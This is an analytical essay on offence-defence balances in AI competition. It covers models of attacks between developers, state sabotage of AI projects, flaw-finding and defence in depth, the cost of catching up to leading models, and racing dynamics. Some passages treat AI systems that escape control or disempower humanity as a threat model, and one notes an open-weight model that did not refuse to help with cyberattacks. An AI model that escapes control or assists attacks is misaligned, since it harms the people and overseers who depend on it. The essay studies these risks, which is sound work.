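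Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one, so they want leaders to hold back. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives people a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on their side. They concede that a long war among the systems could be worse for people than gambling on one. The argument also holds only if the systems' values are fairly independent. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, the population may contain no friendly systems.

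### From AI agents to companies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model suits even a conflict between AI and humanity. People have no takeoff or lag, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a hack that either succeeds completely or fails completely. Companies do have lags, but several of the model's other assumptions fit them badly.

The law makes the biggest difference. In the model, only a failed attack brings a penalty, because no one is left to punish a winner. A company that destroyed a competitor's systems would still be subject to a government. If prosecution and confiscation cut the value of winning from 100 to 20 in the example above, winning would be worth less than the 50 the company gets by leaving its rival alone, so it should not attack even if success is certain.

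Christiano made a related point in the 2014 discussion of KatjaGrace's post. If a team with a budget of $1 billion became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. Another participant replied that an AI system could steal companies' identities and, like the Italian mafia, break up the coordination of the police. Christiano made an exception for rapid, unexpected change. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, though he thought this was not too likely.

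The law can also protect a follower without the follower building anything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose giving defenders a head start by finding and fixing weaknesses before takeoff, and courts and police also give defenders a head start. But a court that takes a year to act cannot stop an attack that takes a week. It can only threaten to punish the attacker afterwards, which deters only a company that controls its own AI. The model allows for AI systems that escape by accident or through their own efforts, and punishing the developer would not deter those systems.

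Developers mostly compete in legal ways that don't eliminate a rival, such as hiring its staff, undercutting its prices and signing exclusive deals. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, is still operating after losing several founders to Meta. The model has only one round, in which the loser disappears. A company that survives a loss can rebuild, so striking first is worth much less than in the model. For companies, the model is mainly useful as a warning about attacks that are fast, permanent and beyond the reach of the law.

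### When the follower attacks

The follower might attack instead. It can strike once the lag, its takeoff time and its attack time have passed, while the leader is safe after its own takeoff and defence times. The follower therefore succeeds only if

attack time + lag < defence time

This condition is much harder to meet. In the two numerical cases above, the left side is 66 in the first and 45 in the second, and the right side is 3 in both. Whenever the condition holds, attack is also quicker than defence, so the leader could have destroyed the follower first. In the model, a follower's attack can therefore work only against a leader that chose not to strike.

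The lag does not protect the leader if the follower can attack without advanced AI. A state with spies, hackers and missiles does not have to wait for its own AI to mature before disabling a rival's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the major powers are already in this position, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. A state that sees a rival about to dominate it through AI can sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Because the rival can do the same, neither can expect to race ahead undisturbed.

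The argument depends on sabotage being much cheaper than protection. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, other countries can easily sabotage the most advanced AI projects at present, because these projects are quite vulnerable to cyberattacks and physical attack. If that is right, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost is below 1, and a developer is unlikely to be able to protect its project alone. A small developer that rents space in a targeted data centre would also lose its computing power, even if no state had a dispute with it.

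The main criticism is that a state has to know when to strike. Missile launches are visible, but an AI project on the verge of a dangerous breakthrough may look much the same from outside as one that is years away. A state may therefore wait too long for proof or start a war on a mistaken suspicion. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly, since destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere.

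In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They favour measures to make the resulting standoff more stable. States would plausibly want to sabotage a threatening project, but they would still have to work out which project is threatening, and when.

Sabotage that is only moderately easy could be worse than sabotage that is very easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are long and destructive. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely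 but tends to be shorter and less destructive. That last finding may not apply to AI projects, because a quick and easy act of sabotage could still set off a long conflict between the states involved.

### Two balances in one rivalry

If either side can attack, a rivalry has two cost ratios, one for each direction of attack. A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Course Correct combines them in an example with two imaginary countries. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland must spend 3 on an invasion for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defence. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so Nationplace needs to spend only 1 on an invasion for every 6 that Countryland spends on defence.

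| Attack | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland on Nationplace | 3 | 1 | 3:1 |
| Nationplace on Countryland | 1 | 6 | 1:6 |

Multiplying the two gives the *compound offence-defence balance*, an idea that goes back to Glaser and Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result, 1:2, is below 1, so the rivalry as a whole favours offence. Countryland is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, which costs it twice as much. For each 1 that Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend 3 if Nationplace is defending and 6 if Nationplace is attacking. Both may therefore prefer to attack, although Nationplace has a strong defence.

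The word "may" is necessary because a compound balance below 1 guarantees less than the essay suggests. Dividing each country's attack cost by its own defence cost and multiplying the two results gives the same number. If that number is below 1, attack must cost less than defence for at least one country, but not necessarily for both. Suppose Nationplace's attack costs 2 instead of 1, and Countryland's defence costs 12 instead of 6. The ratio of each country's attack cost to the other's defence cost stays the same, and so does the compound balance, but attack now costs Nationplace twice as much as defence. Nationplace would still choose attack if it wanted to exhaust its opponent, but probably not if it only wanted to keep its territory.

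Countryland can change the balance by building fortifications. If these raise the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and both countries have reason to defend. The essay then adds a third country, Stateground, which has biological weapons but has never used them on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back. Countryland's new walls would contain the outbreak, which would make that attack more attractive. An alliance with Stateground might protect Countryland better than the walls would.

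A developer could make the same mistake. Strict secrecy may protect its model weights and research from theft but make researchers who want to publish easier to hire away. If keeping them is expensive, hiring replacements from the rival that took them may be cheaper. When both developers do this, salaries rise and each may end up with about as many researchers as before.

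## The view that defence works only for those who can cover every weak point

Countryland's walls stopped one neighbour but tempted another. Most defenders face a milder version of this problem because an attacker can choose any weak point left open. If an attacker needs only one opening, a developer that has closed half of its weak points may be barely safer than one that has closed none. Only developers rich enough to close nearly all of them could then rely on defence.

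### Gaps, then saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes when both sides spend more. One of their two main cases is the search for *zero days*, software flaws that the people who make and use the software do not know about. Suppose a system has N flaws. Attacker and defender search independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, then

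expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9 on average, because the defender has found only one of the attacker's ten. If each side finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is left with 9, and if each finds all 100, with none. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more gaps to exploit. When both search a lot, the defender approaches *saturation*, the point at which it has covered nearly every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive.

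The formula also gives a cost ratio if finding a flaw costs both sides the same. The attacker must find N / (N − D) flaws to expect one that is usable.

| Defender finds | Attacker must find | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 100 | 1.01 |

The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is lowest when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws. At that point the defender has spent 25 times what the attacker needs to spend. The ratio does not rise back above 1 until the defender has found 99 flaws. Beyond that point, the attacker cannot expect to find even one usable flaw, however hard it searches.

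The other main case, a ground invasion, follows the same pattern. The attacker chooses where to strike, while the defender has to spread its army along the whole front. Suppose the front has ten points, at most 1 unit of troops from each side can fight at each point, and the attacker loses 2 units for every unit it overcomes. If both armies have 1 unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets 0.1 units there, and gets 0.8 units through. It gets 1.2 units through when each army has 2, 0.8 when each has 4, and none when each has 5.

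Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the fall of France in 1940. The Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap. They think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much on the war.

The later swing to defence depends on two conditions. Fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there, and the defender must be able to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and interceptors hit nine times in ten, one missile in ten gets through, which means one hit from 10 missiles and 100 hits from 1,000. Enough interceptors might form a solid wall around the ship, but they would get in one another's way long before then. So when both sides spend more, the attack gets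 easier. Hiring arguably fails the first condition, because a richer rival can still offer more after any pay rise.

### Why this favours size

If an attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws, a defender that finds 50 leaves 45 usable, and one that finds 90 leaves 9. If each flaw costs $1 million to find and fix, dealing with 90 costs $90 million, which is 45% of a $200 million budget but 0.45% of a $20 billion one. The number of flaws depends on the system, not its owner's wealth, so this is a fixed cost of defence.

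Partial defence can still be worthwhile on these figures. Each flaw the defender fixes reduces the attacker's expected number of usable flaws by 0.9, whether it is the first fix or the ninetieth. Partial defence becomes bad value when the attacker needs only one flaw, because an attacker with 9 expected usable flaws is almost certain to have at least one. The defender must find more than 99% of the flaws to have an even chance of leaving the attacker with none.

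A small developer may have fewer weak points to cover. It has fewer products, offices and employees than Google, and it can keep its most valuable files on a simple system. If that system has 10 flaws instead of 100, covering them all costs a tenth as much.

Automated tools may also help a small developer. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but highly optimised tools might tend to find the same flaws. If the attacker and defender find the same 50 flaws, the attacker has nothing to use. A small developer that can rent the tool its attackers use may therefore get much of the benefit of saturation without finding every flaw. This helps less if the attacker also has private tools, or if the developer's engineers introduce new flaws faster than the tool can find them.

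### Holes that a defender can only watch

Defenders cannot always remove the weak points they find. A developer can permanently fix a software bug, but an employee who needs access to the model weights for their work remains a possible route for a thief, and the developer can only watch for theft.

Better search helps defenders if they can plug the holes they find, because the supply of holes eventually runs out, but it helps attackers if defenders can only watch the holes, because they can watch only so many at once. For example, a defender that can watch 20 holes at a time can cover them all if the two sides know of only 20. If better tools bring the total to 100, an attacker that picks one at random has an 80% chance of finding it unwatched.

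Watching also has to continue for as long as the hole exists. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least five employees working 40 hours each. This cost is trivial for Microsoft but noticeable for a start-up with 130 staff. AI could reduce it by doing some of the watching. The 20 in the example would then rise along with the 100, and the result would depend on which rose faster.

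### Several fronts at once

A developer may have to protect its software, staff, offices, suppliers and cloud provider, and may lose its secrets if any one of them fails. Economists call this a *weakest-link* contest. In the earlier worked example, the defender held a single piece of ground 75% of the time. If it holds each of five fronts with that probability, and the outcomes are independent, it holds all five only 24% of the time. To hold all five 75% of the time, it would have to hold each about 94% of the time. When chances are proportional to effort, that takes 17 times the attacker's effort at every front, instead of three times.

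Both sides would change their spending in such a contest, however. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, work out what happens when they do. With many fronts, the defender's expected gain is zero even if it has an advantage at each of them, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, give the exact condition. If effort costs both sides the same, the defender always fights only when

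value to defender ≥ (number of fronts − 1) × value to attacker

In the earlier example, where a unit of effort costs the attacker three times what it costs the defender, this solution gives the following chances of holding every front.

| Fronts | Prize worth 16 to both | Prize worth 48 to the attacker, 16 to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |

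With five fronts, the defender fights three-quarters of the time in the middle column and a quarter of the time in the last, and otherwise spends nothing. It still has the threefold cost advantage at every front, but covering all five costs more than what it is defending is worth to it.

Kovenock and colleagues also tested the theory on 96 students at Purdue University. Each attacker had to win at least one of four targets, and each defender had to keep all four. In one version, whoever put more tokens on a target won it. Theory predicts that attackers will then strike one target at random. Attackers struck at most one target over 80% of the time, and defenders covered all four about 90% of the time. In the other version, putting more tokens on a target only improved the odds of winning it. Theory predicts that attackers will then spread their tokens evenly, but nearly half the time they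 put everything on one target. Both sides spent more than predicted in both versions. When the prize for attackers doubled, they spent more, defenders spent less, and attackers won more often. This suggests that a small developer is at a disadvantage against a rival with more to gain, though students playing for about $25 may not be a good guide to how companies behave.

In other contests, a side can lose at one point and still hold the rest. In the *Colonel Blotto* game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the players try to win as many as possible. If there are three battlefields and a player with 6 units puts 2 on each, a player with only 3 units can put them all on one battlefield and win it, despite losing the other two. Hiring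 often works more like this than theft of model weights does, since a lab that loses some of its founders keeps the rest, whereas a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

Large developers may also get more protection from each dollar. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe *infrastructure investments*, which strengthen a player on every battlefield at once. Suppose one unit of extra protection costs $1 per front, so that protecting 5 fronts costs $5 and protecting 50 costs $50. A central system that protects every front equally well for $10 would save money for a developer with 50 fronts but not for one with 5. A small developer therefore needs less protection in total but pays more per front, unless a supplier sells it a share in a larger system.

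When the fronts come one after another, an early loss can affect the later contests. Suppose two equal players compete for a prize of 64, which goes to the first to win two battles, and each player's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its share of the spending. If each has won one battle, both spend 16 on the last. But after the first battle, the loser spends only 3 on the second, against the winner's 9, because it would still have to win a third. The winner of the first battle wins the prize 87.5% of the time. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, show that this *discouragement effect* persists even in some contests that can go on forever. It weakens when an unexpected event can wipe out a lead. A follower in AI may therefore have good reason to keep competing if it expects a new technique to erase the leader's advantage.

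### One defence behind another

Five defences can do much better if the attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose that each holds 75% of the time and that their failures are independent. If they guard five separate ways in, at least one fails 76% of the time. If all five guard the same way in, one behind another, they all fail only 0.1% of the time. Security specialists call this layering *defence in depth*.

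Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives the basic formula. If N attackers each face n layers, and each layer fails with probability p, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Andrew Lohn wrote that paper at RAND, an American research organisation. After moving to Georgetown University, he applied the formula to AI. Today's automated attacks mostly repeat the same technique, so a defence that stops one usually stops the rest. AI could make each attempt different, so in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asks how many more layers a defender needs as the number of independent attempts grows.

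A developer needs surprisingly few layers of defence to make a breach unlikely, and none of them has to be close to perfect. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by five attackers at about 0.1%. Against a million attackers, 25 such layers do the same, so 200,000 times as many attackers require only two and a half times as many layers. The defender can also stack layers at each way in. If there are five ways in and each has one layer that holds 75% of the time, the chance that none of the five gives way is 24%. With three such layers at each, that chance rises to 92%.

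The layers must not share a weakness, though. In Lohn's earlier paper, a *dependence factor* measures how much more likely a layer is to fail when those before it have failed. If the factor is 1.5 for the weak layers above, the chance that one of five attackers gets through all ten rises from 0.1% to about 4%. Ten security products that all accept the same stolen administrator password may amount to a single layer. Similarity among attackers helps the defender, because a million AI agents that run on the same model and make the same mistakes are closer to one attacker than to a million.

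An attacker may also learn from its failures. In Lohn's most pessimistic case, it breaks each layer on its second attempt and the layer stays broken, so ten layers give way after 20 attempts. Such an attacker always gets through eventually unless the defender catches it first. In one of Lohn's examples, there are 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The chance that any attacker gets through undetected is a little under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate cuts that chance to around one in a hundred million. Lohn assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer whenever it catches an attacker, and that attackers don't tell one another what they've learned.

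Defenders do not have to be as fast as attackers. In Lohn's earlier model, if an attacker breaks one layer a day and the defender takes ten days to find and expel the attacker, a little over ten layers are enough. If AI makes the attacker ten times faster and the defender no faster, the defender needs over a hundred. Lohn thinks it is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Networks and human victims limit the speed of many attacks, and defenders can slow attacks further, for instance by requiring a person to approve large file transfers.

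This is the best evidence against the view that only the largest developers can defend themselves, since a small developer could plausibly afford three layers of defence at each entry point but not the removal of the last few flaws in every hundred. It comes from a model, however, which Lohn offers as a way to build intuition about scale. Each layer can also slow down or annoy the people who work behind it, and this may matter more to a start-up that competes by moving quickly than the money it spends on security.

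### Defence that gives the attacker a reason to invest

Attackers can also spend money on defeating the particular defences they face. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose investment in AI has two effects. It makes attacks more powerful against any defender, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, for example because the attacker learns to evade its detectors. The second effect, the *adversarial discount*, does nothing against a defender that has no AI. So when a defender invests more in AI, the attacker has more to gain from investing too.

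In a simplified version of his model, where the two sides start with even odds,

chance of a breach = h / (h + 1 + δd)

where h is the power of the attack, d is the defender's investment and δ is how effective each unit of that investment is. Suppose that investing in AI raises h from 1 to 1.2 and cuts δ from 1 to 0.5.

| Defender's investment | Breach if attacker does not invest | Breach if attacker invests | Attacker's gain from investing |
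|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 8.3 points |
| 50 | 1.9% | 4.4% | 2.5 points |

Defence still lowers the chance of a breach in both columns. But the attacker gains most from investing when the defender has invested moderately, which may be all a small developer can afford. With these made-up numbers, that developer is still better off than with no defence, even if its investment provokes the attacker to invest too. Its chance of a breach falls from 50% to 25% if the attacker doesn't respond, and to 37.5% if it does.

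A defender can also use AI to find flaws in its own systems. Bono expects this to shrink the discount without removing it. Attackers can adapt to a new defence immediately, while the defender has to test each fix to make sure it does not break something its customers depend on.

His main result concerns the number of *attack surfaces*, which are the separate parts of an organisation that an attacker can target. He compares how much a little attacker investment raises the risk of a breach with how much a little defender investment lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender, the reverse of the cost ratio. If a fixed security team has to divide its attention among N surfaces, the ratio before either side has invested is

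k × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where k is the ratio for a single surface, and γ runs from 0, if a warning on one surface tells the defender nothing about the others, to 1, if it is just as useful everywhere. Suppose k is 0.2, which strongly favours defence. With ten surfaces and no shared warnings, the ratio is 2 and the attacker has the advantage. With full sharing it is 0.2 again, however many surfaces there are. Halfway between, at γ = 0.5, it is 0.36, so partial sharing brings most of the benefit.

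This offers small developers a way to cover many weak points without a large security budget, particularly if they share warnings. An intruder that tries the same trick on six labs is easier to recognise from all six labs' records than from one lab's. But Bono argues that organisations will share too little, because each bears the cost of sharing while the benefits go to everyone. He also argues that they will spend too much on private defences that mainly send attackers to somebody else. He bases these claims on standard economic reasoning rather than on the model, which also leaves out the cost of combining warnings. Shared warnings also don't stop an attacker from getting in through a compromised supplier. They help the defender only afterwards, when the intruder starts to act.

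### Do these balances change much?

History gives some reason to think the balance between attack and defence is harder to shift than all these models can make it look. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, both for hackers and for the companies they attack. Intrusions are still common, but hackers have not made the internet unusable. One explanation is that most attackers also have something to defend. A country that conquers territory has to hold it, and a company that steals a rival's secrets has to protect them from other thieves. A technology that makes attack easier therefore makes attackers more vulnerable too.

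Defenders also adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the expected losses, or stop sending carriers within range. The drones can cost the navy at most the value of its ships, and the actual cost may be far lower. A prediction that assumes attacks will improve but defences won't will tend to exaggerate the damage.

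The historical record is less steady than this suggests. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls, and machine guns and barbed wire helped produce the deadlock of the First World War. A stable balance between states can also hide a large change for individuals, since one person with a modern rifle can kill far more people than one with a musket. Adaptation also takes time. A navy that loses one carrier can protect the others, but a developer cannot recall model weights once a thief has copied them.

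Adaptation also depends on money. If a lab's secrets are worth $1 billion to it, a defence that costs $200 million is worth buying, but the lab cannot buy it if it has only $50 million. The average cost of attack and defence across the industry could stay the same while labs like this one lost the ability to protect themselves. Investors might lend the lab the rest of the money, but it would first have to persuade them that its secrets were worth $1 billion, and it would want to do so without revealing them.

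## The view that followers catch up more cheaply than leaders advance

A rival can close the gap with the leader without stealing its model weights, by training a model that is just as good. This gets cheaper every year. In this contest, the follower is the attacker and the leader is the defender. The lead matters for safety because a developer that is four months ahead can use some of that time to test its model, or help others prepare for what it can do, before anyone else has one like it.

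### Why cheaper training helps both sides

A lead can survive even though others keep catching up, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain. Training gets cheaper for two reasons. Newer chips do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. Their model combines the two:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

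Here f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5.

The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the richest developer too. Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on training a model and a follower $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. After a little over two years, the follower can train the model that once cost the leader $1 billion. But by then the leader can spend $1 billion to train a model that would once have cost $10 billion, so the follower has reached only the leader's old position.

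The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain. In other fields, such as share trading, a tiny advantage is worth a lot because the slightly faster program takes the profit. Pilz and colleagues also list reasons the gap may widen. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, design their own chips, and have stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

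If the largest investors reach new capabilities first, they will usually reach dangerous ones first too. They could then use their best models to build defences, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works only if the developer notices the dangerous capability, which may take thorough testing, and if a defence exists. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse model.

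Even when a defence exists, people need time to install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A leader that finds a flaw months early therefore protects users only if they receive the fix before a follower's model can exploit the flaw.

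### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is an imperfect way to compare followers with leaders, because some followers keep their weights private. But many developers with less computing power publish theirs, particularly in China.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method counts a near tie as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

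The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often run open-weight models through outside companies that may not run them well. The comparison leaves out models that leaders have built but not released.

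The lag varies a lot between open-weight releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from the day a public closed model first matched each model's score to the day that model's weights came out. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

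An overall score can also hide a longer lag in a dangerous field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. The model did much worse when British and American government institutes tested its ability to attack software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model the institutes had tested but still far behind the leaders. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

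In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cyber lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, and warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

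In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3, using a different index. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag shrank until July and then grew. Under either result, defenders have about half a year or less before open-weight models catch up.

### What it costs to match a model

The cost of catching up depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Estimates of this range from about threefold a year to about 60-fold, and they measure different things. The lower figure fits studies of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance on one well-defined task. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to predict text to a given accuracy halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold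 a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other colleagues later put the results of many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a gain of around sixfold a year.

The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 article *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It is an estimate of how quickly later developers can reproduce a capability that others have already reached, including the help they get from better data and from *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers). A leader trying to reach a new capability has no better model to learn from, so the figure of 60 describes followers' progress better than leaders'.

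If efficiency improves g times a year, then

cost of matching a model after t years = original cost / gᵗ

| Time since the original | Gain of 3 times a year | Gain of 6 times a year | Gain of 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 74% | 51% |
| 4 months | 69% | 55% | 26% |
| 7 months | 53% | 35% | 9% |
| 12 months | 33% | 17% | 2% |

These percentages give the follower's cost as a share of the leader's, and all of them are below 100%, which favours the follower. At a lag of four months, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $690 million at the lowest rate of progress and about $260 million at the highest. A leader cannot raise this share by spending more on the old model. Its only option is to build a better one, which the follower can then also match for less.

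In real cases, catching up can take even less computation. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and its estimated training computation was about an eighth as large. The scores and computing estimates are uncertain, and one pair of models is weak evidence of a general rate, since Anthropic may not have been trying to keep the computation low.

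Followers also need computing power for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If they could just copy the leaders' methods, they would not need so many experiments. A follower must find out which methods work and then train a model for perhaps three months, during which the leader continues to advance.

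Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. It could invent better methods, but the leaders have more researchers and more computing power for experiments. It could also reproduce the leaders' inventions. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish their models. Ho expects the third way, distillation, to help followers most. He thinks it probably reduces a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

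The observed lag of four to seven months gives a rough check on these figures. At a gain of 3 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 months to match a leader's model. At 6 times it needs 15 months, and at 60 times about 7. The observed lag is hard to reconcile with the two lower rates if the tenfold gap applies to the models themselves. Followers may be catching up at closer to the higher rate, or they may concentrate more of their computing power on their best model.

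A follower can match a leader's old model cheaply and still be behind its current one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). Nearly all published lags are backward-looking. The forward-looking gap matters more to a developer deciding whether to slow down, but it has to be forecast.

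### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race affects the precautions that developers take. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

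Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That is worth its while if its chance of a safe success, s − Δ, is higher than s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep the follower from trying as long as

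s ≤ Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. To put this in months, suppose that dropping every precaution would save a developer a year. A four-month lead then makes Δ one third. If enmity is 1, the leader can afford only a third of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is two thirds. If enmity is one half, the leader can afford two thirds of full precautions. If enmity is one third or less, it can afford all of them. If it has no lead, it takes no precautions at all unless enmity is zero.

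Extra teams can make the race more dangerous, because two of them are more likely to be close together at the front. Better information also raises the danger in this model, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions further. This suggests that public rankings of AI models could add to the danger, although defenders can also use them to see how long they have to prepare.

In the model, precautions only slow a developer down, and a single winner takes everything. In practice, a company that releases an AI model two months late keeps most of its customers and may gain some by being careful. The model therefore probably understates how much caution is possible with a short lead. It does explain why a developer might decide how cautious to be based on the size of its lead.

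Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer followed such a rule, the leader would pause only when it was well ahead, and two developers level with each other would both continue, even if each would have preferred to stop.

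### The pauses of 2026

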